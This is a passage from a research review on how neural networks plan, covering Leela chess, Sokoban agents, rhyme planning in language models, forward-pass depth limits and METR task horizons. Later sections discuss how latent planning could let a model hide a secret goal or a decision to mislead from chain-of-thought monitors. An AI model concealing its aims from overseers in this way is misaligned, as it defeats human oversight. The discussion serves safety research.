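Part of that gain may not come from recovering a discarded answer. With the adjustment, Leela also solved about a third of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so a bolder network will do better on them whatever caused its earlier failures. But adjustments in random directions helped far less, and the late shift towards safety matches the moves Leela played instead of the solutions. A preference for safe play is probably a main cause, though no one has traced exactly how the network implements it.

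Leela's network seems to have learned a preference for quiet moves that serves it well in most games, and to apply it in these positions, where it does harm. Training on these positions would have taught it to play the solution. Like AlphaZero's network, it learns to imitate a search. Its target is each move's share of the search's visits, and the moves that look best get the most. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the discarded puzzles, and the right move got 93.1% of the visits on average.

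Leela therefore shows that heuristics can override a plan. Predicting its moves from its look-ahead would give the wrong answer in thousands of positions. Leela also shows that a system can be more capable than its behaviour suggests. Its moves alone suggest that it cannot see these wins, but a small adjustment to one layer makes it play most of the winning moves.

That weakens any argument that AI systems are safe because they failed to plan in tests. The override isn't reassuring either. Leela's cautious habits protect its own king, and they overrode the plan because caution usually worked in its training games. A system trained differently could have habits that override a harmless plan as easily as a harmful one.

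### An agent that no one taught to plan

Leela learned from the results of a search, so some of its foresight could be a compressed copy of what the search had worked out. The puzzle game Sokoban provides a test without that complication. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

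Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play the box-pushing game Sokoban by reinforcement learning alone. They gave it no search, no model of the game's rules and no examples of good play. It received a reward for each box on a target, a larger reward for finishing, and a small penalty for every step. The network has three layers, which run three times before each move. It carries a memory from one move to the next, laid out as a grid that matches the board.

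After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of levels it had never seen. Three networks with planning structure built into their design solved 84%, 57% and 56%. With seven boxes instead of four, the agent's success fell by only 3.5%. Forcing it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start, which gave it more time to compute but no new information, raised its success on harder levels by about 5%.

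Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by an agent's behaviour, without requiring any particular mechanism, so their results do not show whether the agent forms a plan internally.

### Finding the route, watching it form and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained an agent of the same design and examined it in three steps.

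The researchers first looked for a plan. For every square on the board, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and in which direction a box would next leave it. The answers can't be known for certain until the level is over, but simple probes predicted them from the agent's memory at that one square, and did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined into paths from boxes to targets.

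They then watched the paths form. The agent extended them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they met. When a direct route turned out to be blocked, the arrows shifted to a longer one, and sometimes the agent reassigned a box to another target. They also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. Over those runs, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent went on to do.

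Computer scientists call this way of finding a route bidirectional search, and it can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to check. If there were three options for each push, searching from one end for a ten-push route would involve 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possibilities. Searching five pushes from each end would involve 2 × 3⁵ = 486. The saving on a real board is smaller because many routes cross. The Sokoban agent's method is more sophisticated than that of the office robot with its to-do list, which worked only backwards from its goal.

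The last step was to change the agent's plan. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They edited its memory to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to make the first square of the long route point along that route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also made random edits of the same size.

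| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random edit | Box goes the long way | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates for random edits varied widely between attempts, so the comparison is less precise than it looks. The researchers also had to repeat the edit to the short route at every step, so they were enforcing a new plan throughout, not just introducing it once. But the arrows elsewhere on the board also changed to fit the long route, which shows that the edit had changed the plan the agent followed.

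The order of changes during training supports the same interpretation. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once its memory contained clear arrows.

### Walking in circles to think

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on difficult standard levels. The probe for box movements was right more than 90% of the time, even 50 steps in advance. Editing the network's memory was harder than on levels built for the purpose. An edit sent a box in the chosen direction 49% of the time, and in 82.5% of cases an edit worked for at least one of the three other directions. Edits to the agent's path rarely had any effect. The network therefore seems to plan mainly the box routes and fit the agent's path around them.

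The same experiments help explain why thinking time matters. In the levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes. Standing still for six steps prevented this mistake and raised the success rate on harder levels by 4.7%.

The agent also learned to make this time for itself. Early in a level, it would sometimes walk in a small circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained agents that could wait for a smaller penalty than walking, and these agents replaced many of the circles with waiting. Reinforcement learning had taught the agent to delay irreversible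 moves until its plan was better, although the reward had no term for planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues were less sure that the agent searches among several plans, as a chess program does. They found no estimates of a plan's value in the agent's memory, and concluded with low confidence that it uses heuristics to improve a single plan. Bush and colleagues had seen signs that the agent evaluates its routes, so the two groups agreed that the agent forms a plan but disagreed about how.

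### A plan made of local rules

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), does a lot to settle this. It explains much of the mechanism using the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

The memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, each covering the whole board. The researchers found that 59 of them store the plan. High activity at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. To check, they erased what these channels carried over from one move to the next, though the agent could still recompute it from the current board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not explain the difference.

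Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps ten to fifty, so the agent can plan two different pushes across the same square. The agent stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first push.

Small sets of weights, which act in the same way at every square, build the routes:

- Some mark the first squares of a route next to each box and each target.
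- Others extend a route by one square in its current direction, and more weakly around a corner, so a route runs straight until something stops it.
- Walls produce negative activity. It spreads back along a route that has run into them and erases the last part, which lets another route grow in its place.
- Where two directions compete for the same square in the short-term channels, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

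Each of these rules is a heuristic that reaches only a few squares. Together they produce a route when they are repeated over the whole board with a shared memory, and this route can predict the agent's pushes 50 steps ahead. The researchers tested the rule about walls by reversing the sign of the negative activity in one level, and the agent planned a route straight through the wall. They found the same main components in four other networks they had trained from different random starting points.

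Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly one uses the word. The agent holds competing routes and chooses between them, but it does not score each complete plan. It favours whichever route connects first with strong activity, which is usually the shorter one because routes grow at a steady rate. When Taufeeque and colleagues artificially started two routes, each with two squares left to complete, the agent chose a 13-square route over a 7-square one.

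They argue that this makes the agent a real example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. Training penalised every step, yet the agent's internal measure of a good route ignores length. The mismatch is slight, and the agent's goal is still only to put boxes on targets. The example shows that training can produce an internal standard that differs from the reward, but it does not show that the difference becomes dangerous.

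The agent's planning depth is also limited. On boards much larger than those in training, the activity fades as a route grows, and the plan fails after 10 to 15 squares. The agent originally failed on winding levels more than 15 squares across, but multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve levels up to 25 squares across. As with Leela, the agent's machinery could do more after a small change than its failures had suggested.

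### Comparing the two games

The Sokoban agent is the cleaner test of whether training can create planning. Leela learned to match the output of a search, which covers only the next move, so it still had to develop its own way of representing the third move. But its training encouraged this unusually directly. The Sokoban agent had to learn by trial and error that thinking about later pushes helps.

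The Sokoban result fills the gap left by Shah's comparison with himself, because in that game gradient descent did combine heuristics into a planner. It produced both the rules and the memory they operate on. A system trained this way therefore need not be too short-sighted to plan.

The network's design helped by making it easy to spread a route from square to square in a memory shaped like the board, and to keep extending it by running the same layers repeatedly. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid with a memory without that layout, the agent solved only 74% of levels. Bush and colleagues did find evidence of planning in a more ordinary network without a memory, and in a second game, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

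Both games are also small, closed worlds in which the player sees the whole board, the rules never change, and a move always has the same immediate effect. Planning 50 steps ahead is easier when most of those steps follow a corridor, so the figure is weak evidence of how far ahead a network could plan when other people react and information is missing. It also cannot be compared with Leela's seven moves, each of which has to account for an opponent.

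The goals are also fixed and end with the game. Sokoban levels in these experiments usually had a limit of 120 steps, and the agent gained nothing by preparing for anything after that. When it pushed a box into a position that made the level impossible, it walked in circles until time ran out.

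## Planning found inside language models

A Sokoban agent has a board to plan on and a reward that depends on where the boxes end up. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which might not seem to require planning any further ahead. Rhyming poetry is a convenient test of whether a model does plan ahead, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and the model must write all the other words first.

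### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, often picks a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet, then writes towards it. They had expected the model to improvise, writing whatever made sense and looking for a rhyme on reaching the end of the line.

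Their main example begins with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude followed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how Claude produced the second line, the researchers trained another network to imitate part of Claude's computation using features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" were activating features for "rabbit" and "habit".

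The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude itself at the line break, and Claude could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. This line also lacks the word "like", because the "rabbit" features had been promoting words that introduce a comparison.

The researchers also inserted words that Claude had not chosen. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time, even where it spoiled the rhyme. A line about moonlight changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, they tried inserting "green" at different points, and it worked only at the line break.

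The suppression experiment is the stronger evidence, because removing "rabbit" changed the line Claude wrote, which shows that Claude had been relying on that word. Inserting a word shows only that Claude can use a plan it is given. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed these features in the other poems, or Claude may sometimes improvise. Their method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose successful cases to publish, so the work establishes that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme but not how often it does.

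### Two conditions for a latent plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rabbit experiment into a general definition. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study. In their definition, a model has a latent plan for a word or concept if it contains an internal representation that does two things:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word at some point after the next one.
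- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. If so, the model is planning forward. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so it is not planning backward and, by this definition, has no plan.

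A probe cannot establish either condition. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict the number it will write five places later, although counting in twos takes no planning. Probes can also pick up information that a model never uses. *Emergent response planning in LLMs* reports that simple probes can read properties of a whole response, including its length and the multiple-choice answer at its end, from a model's activity on the prompt, and calls this planning. Hanna and Ameisen dispute that it is planning. Hard questions tend to get long answers, for example, so a probe could predict length just by detecting that a question is hard.

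### One word ahead

The shortest plan that fits the definition spans two words. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" is the next word. Hanna and Ameisen gave 458 descriptions of this kind to five openly available Qwen-3 models, which range from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time. Success on the "an" cases rose with model size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right. The smaller models sometimes failed even when they had worked out the answer. On a similar task about animals leaving a group, some of them worked out that one dog remained and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

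In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and they fed into features that favour "an". Switching the planning features off in cases the models had got right made "an" less likely. When the models had got a case wrong, multiplying the same features by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not help. The boost also worked in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which have the necessary mechanism but activate far fewer of these features when they fail.

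Neither change made much difference where "a" was correct. English uses "a" far more often than "an", so writing "a" is a good heuristic, and a model needs the plan only when "an" is correct. As in Leela's chess puzzles, the plan and the heuristic both influence the same choice, and when they conflict, the smaller language models usually follow the heuristic.

Hanna and Ameisen report that the larger models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number they have had to calculate. They use this to argue against a simpler explanation, that the models treat "an accountant" as a single long word and are just starting it when they write "an". A phrase like "is 1 dog left" is unlikely to be stored as one word.

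### How much of a line the rhyme shapes

The same models did much less planning when they wrote verse. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, mostly without planning it ahead. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active, and the model then retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first line.

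To test for planning, the researchers weakened the features for that rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different one. The two largest models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The rest of the line often changed too, but the new wording did not prepare for the new rhyme. With the feature changes still in place, the models reached the new rhyme just as easily from the original wording. In a small minority of poems, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a specific word, such as "night", early enough to set up a short phrase like "in the night".

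Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference while the model was reading a new line. Without this change, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

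Maar and colleagues then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to supply a last word. Without the first line, the model had no word to rhyme with, so any preference for the right sound had to come from the wording of the second line. All the models chose the right sound more often than chance, and they did about as well on lines they had written under the push. Maar and colleagues conclude that latent planning is present in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

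The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the rhyme during their test, so it needed little help from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed every source of help except the wording, so their test could detect even slight preparation. They also deleted only the last word, so a model that began to prepare three or four words from the end would pass, since "Bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light". In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the rhyme's influence in the four couplets examined, and they usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Most likely, many models fit the last few words to a rhyme, but few build a whole line around it.

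A similar explanation may apply to the choice between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues could shift this choice in all 23 models by pushing them towards a different answer, such as "heart" instead of "eye". The push may activate a weak mechanism that is seldom active in small models otherwise.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

Claude stored its planned rhyme at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether open models do the same, using Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

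They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word. In larger models, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the new line. The gap in accuracy grew from 11 points in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 points in the largest. For comparison, they also trained probes on ordinary text, which predicted eight tokens ahead (a token is a word or word fragment) no better than a guess based on how common each word is. The rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, so models represent it further ahead than they normally represent text.

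Ma and Rui then used activation patching, for instance taking the activity at the line break in a poem whose first line ended in "fear" and putting it into a poem whose first line ended in "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activity at the best layer gave the second line the new rhyme in 63% of attempts. In every other model the effect was close to zero, even where the probes had worked well. Replacing the activity at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in nearly all but the smallest models. Apart from Gemma-3-27B, these models evidently take the rhyme directly from that word. Information about the rhyme is present at the line break, but it has little or no influence on what they write.

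| Model | New rhyme after replacing activity at the first line's last word | New rhyme after replacing activity at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

These figures come from replacing the activity at every layer at once, so the figure for Gemma-3-27B at the line break differs slightly from 63%.

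In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the line to the line break about halfway through the network's 62 layers. Five attention heads do most of the copying. When Ma and Rui replaced only what these heads carried between the two positions, the model used the new rhyme in 57% of attempts. That is 90% of the 63% they got by replacing everything at the best layer. These numbers are rough because they used only five pairs of poems, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%.

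Size alone does not explain which models do this. Maar and colleagues found the same use of the line break in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, but Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, shows almost none. Some detail of design or training must also matter, but no one has identified it.

### Whole paragraphs

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for plans on a larger scale by trying to recover the next paragraph from the activity of Llama 3.2 3B at the blank line between two paragraphs. In one method, they transplanted the activity into a copy of the model that had no other text as input, and the copy generated text from it. In the other, a trained mapping turned the activity into a summary that a separate program could expand into text.

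The results were scored by similarity to the paragraph the model actually wrote. A copy of the model given no information scored 0.20, and the model scored 0.82 when it regenerated the paragraph from all the preceding text. The transplant scored 0.43 and the trained mapping 0.55. The uninformed copy scored 0.50 when shown the first five tokens of the real paragraph, so the activity at the blank line is about as informative as those tokens. It mostly indicates the topic. The mapping recovered at least a related subject in 76% of cases, but anything beyond basic details in only 3%. Attempts to recover an outline of the whole document did even worse.

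The information also appears late. When Gemma 2 9B wrote about two assigned topics in turn, text decoded from its internal activity barely resembled the second topic until the model reached the break between the two.

Pochinkov and colleagues count any advance information about later text as planning, and they leave open how much the model depends on it. The transplant shows that the transplanted activity is enough to steer a copy of the model that has no other context. In normal use, the model can also reread its instructions, so it may not need a stored plan for the paragraph.

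### How many steps fit in one forward pass

None of these experiments studied a model close to the strongest of late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and the open models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Outsiders cannot inspect the internal activity of the leading commercial models, but can test them on problems that require a latent plan.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a puzzle that resembles a railway map. Several lines of equal length run outwards from a central station. The model receives the links between neighbouring stations and the name of one terminus, and must immediately name the first stop on the way there. The lines look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the route internally, and longer lines need more steps.

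A tiny network trained from scratch managed three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after extra training on the puzzle. GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that Xu and colleagues could not train further, managed seven with its written reasoning turned off and a few solved examples in the prompt. They counted a model as successful if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of lines, so these figures are the greatest depths at which the ability was detected, and the models may not be reliable there. When models could write out the route, they learned to solve 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

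The main limit seems to be discovering the method during training. Models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some with eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. This fits the way gradient descent builds up partial rules. In this puzzle, a rule that traces only part of the route does not improve the answer, so training has nothing to strengthen. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks learned to trace at least 15 steps in one pass because their training mixed easy puzzles with hard ones. Ordinary training data also contains problems of many depths, and might teach deeper planning in the same way. But GPT-5.4 still stopped at seven steps, which is some evidence that ordinary training had not done so by early 2026, at least for this kind of problem.

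Later models may well plan more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training a model to predict existing text does little to encourage planning, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the noun. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes. Maar and colleagues also found stronger planning in models further trained to follow instructions.

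### Why the range matters for safety

A language model can consult the internal activity it produced for earlier words, but its fixed number of layers still limits how many dependent steps it can compute without writing them out, because each layer can read only what lower layers computed. The model therefore has to put plans with more dependent steps into its text, where people or other programs can read them. Xu and colleagues see their results as support for monitoring the chain of thought. Hanna and Ameisen write that a model with strong latent planning could pursue a secret goal without alerting anyone who reads its reasoning.

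This protection covers plans with many steps, but a plan with few steps can still affect a lot of text. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote out reasoning that justified it. The answer was simple enough to hold internally, but it could shape everything the model wrote before giving it. A model could likewise decide internally to mislead someone and work out the details in sentences that look innocent. Reading the text would then reveal the steps but perhaps not their purpose. Tools that read internal activity might help reveal that purpose. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study published in July 2026, describes a way to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words, and reports that models use these concepts to carry the intermediate steps of silent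 reasoning.

Models are also getting better at solving problems without written reasoning, though more slowly than they are improving with it. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* measures mathematics problems by how long they take people, and assumes that the length models can solve without written reasoning doubles every nine months. For software tasks with written reasoning, it assumes five months. On those trends, a model that can do 40-hour software tasks would manage only 16-minute mathematics problems without written reasoning. Task length is a poor measure of planning depth. According to the same post, a model can find an obscure detail in 200,000 words in one forward pass, which might take a person over an hour but needs no plan.

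Developers could also remove the limit on purpose. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that teaches a model to predict its own later internal states at several distances ahead at once, and reports better results on tasks that need longer reasoning and planning. The researchers set the distances by hand and propose letting them vary in future. A bigger change would be an architecture that reasons at length in internal activity instead of words. Redwood Research warns that this could immediately make models as capable without written reasoning as they are with it.

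## From single steps to tasks that last days

GPT-5.4 could trace only seven dependent steps without writing anything down, yet AI systems released in the same year finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a whole day. They can do this because a model that writes can use many thousands of forward passes in sequence instead of fitting the whole job into one.

Developers also put the model inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that repeatedly carries out the model's requests and returns the results. Through the scaffold, the model can save notes to a file, search code, run tests and read error messages. Developers call a model that works in this loop an agent. An agent can keep a to-do list like the office robot's in text and files.

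### What writing adds to a fixed network

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network with a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows mathematically how much writing out intermediate steps helps such a network. Without those steps, and with limited numerical precision, it can solve only problems that a circuit of simple logic gates could solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. Determining whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, a problem known as parity, is a standard example outside this class.

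With T written steps, the same kind of network can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Parity then becomes easy, because the network can write "odd" or "even" after each digit of the string using only the last word it wrote and the next digit.

The number of written steps has to grow with the problem. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer can compute only slightly more if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but considerably more if it grows in proportion to the length itself. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that means about ten steps in the first case and about a thousand in the second.

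These theorems concern what a network could compute with the right weights. Gradient descent might never find those weights, although it soon did in the railway puzzle when models could write out their route.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a simpler task to measure how much written reasoning helps. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of its five-letter words, then a list of those words, and asked for the sum of their numbers. Each word is one step, in which the model looks up a number and adds it. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tested could not handle more than six words with 80% accuracy. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. Parts of a sum can be computed in parallel, so this is not a pure test of serial computation.

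### The arithmetic of long jobs

Each additional step is also another chance to go wrong. Suppose that every step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the job. A job of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. The length at which the chance of success falls to s is

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length with an 80% chance of success | Length with a 50% chance of success |
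|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 2 steps | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 22 steps | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 223 steps | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 2,231 steps | about 6,931 steps |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that models that write one token after another are doomed because their errors compound. Sinha and colleagues point out that small improvements compound too. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can manage. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% gains only half a point on a test of single steps, which looks like stagnation, but the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to 138.

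Repairing mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to about 693. Programming suits this method well because a faulty program often produces an error message, and the agent can restore an earlier version.

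The gain from repairing mistakes depends on the agent being able to see and reverse them. An agent that has misunderstood a request may write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and its program will pass them. An AI system trying to deceive its overseers would also benefit less from repair, because it could not undo a slip that someone had already noticed.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

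The formula assumes that a slip at one step does not affect the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplying one word per turn and asking for a running total. The models did not have to plan or to recall facts from training. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until the 69th turn.

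The models got worse as they went along, which could have been because the text was growing longer or because it now contained their own mistakes. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. When the earlier answers contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The same models did worse as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no more resistant to this than smaller ones. This is probably because training on existing text teaches a model to continue in the same vein, and text full of errors usually continues with more errors.

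The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, may weaken a model's tendency to continue the pattern of earlier text. They also suggest that because these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, they may treat each turn almost as a new task. The models' written reasoning supports the second explanation, since it did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the old history also reduced the problem in models that don't reason first.

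Starting afresh works for running totals because only the latest total matters. It would work less well in a long project, because an agent that ignores its earlier attempts may repeat an approach that has already failed.

### An old dispute about long puzzles

The difference between knowing a plan and carrying it out also helps explain a dispute from 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Many readers took this as proof that the models could not really reason.

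A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time. It will solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, which take 127 moves. With ten disks and 1,023 moves, it will solve 36%, and with twelve disks and 4,095 moves, less than 2%. The model understands the method equally well at every size, but a graph of these scores looks like a sudden collapse in understanding.

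Sinha and colleagues explained Apple's results this way. The models followed the correct plan for many moves before they went wrong, so they evidently had the right plan. The Apple team had also found that giving the models the solution method did not help, which fits a failure of execution. Another critic, Alex Lawsen, argued that some puzzles required more text than the models could produce and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. But random slips don't explain the Apple team's observation that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which performance collapsed.

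The dispute is now mainly of historical interest because it concerned models from early 2025 working without tools. An agent that can run code can make all 4,095 moves with a short program.

### Measuring jobs by human time

Few real jobs divide into countable steps, so METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a job by how long it takes a person. It introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

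*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times its tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. When it has no reliable human time, it usually uses an expert's estimate. The professionals start without background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, though someone who knew the code might finish much sooner.

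Each agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR (2026) then fits this curve to an agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

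The estimates have risen quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (which powered the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, the two quantities that matter when calculating the chance of completing a long job. It also credits improvements in reasoning and tool use.

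In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new set, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old one. The estimated time horizon for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. People were timed on only five of the 31 longest tasks, so the upper end of the scale relies largely on estimated times.

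### How much the numbers can bear

This set also soon became too easy for the strongest models, and METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction cut some of them by 20%. METR also examined how much other reasonable choices would change the result. Using only its private tasks reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7.

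Failures on easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few actual failures on those tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks.

In May 2026, METR added an early estimate of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the model can often complete tasks that take a person a full working day, but weak evidence of how much further it can go.

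The compounding-error model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon, as in the table of steps. For Opus 4.6 it was roughly a tenth. Failures on easy tasks explain some of the gap, since the ratio rises to about a quarter when METR removes those failures. But tasks of equal length also differ in how hard they are for an AI. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with six attempts at each task passed about a third of these tasks every time and failed about a third every time. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have passed all six on only one task in 64. Its failures therefore seem to depend more on the particular task than on random slips.

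The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as that time rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

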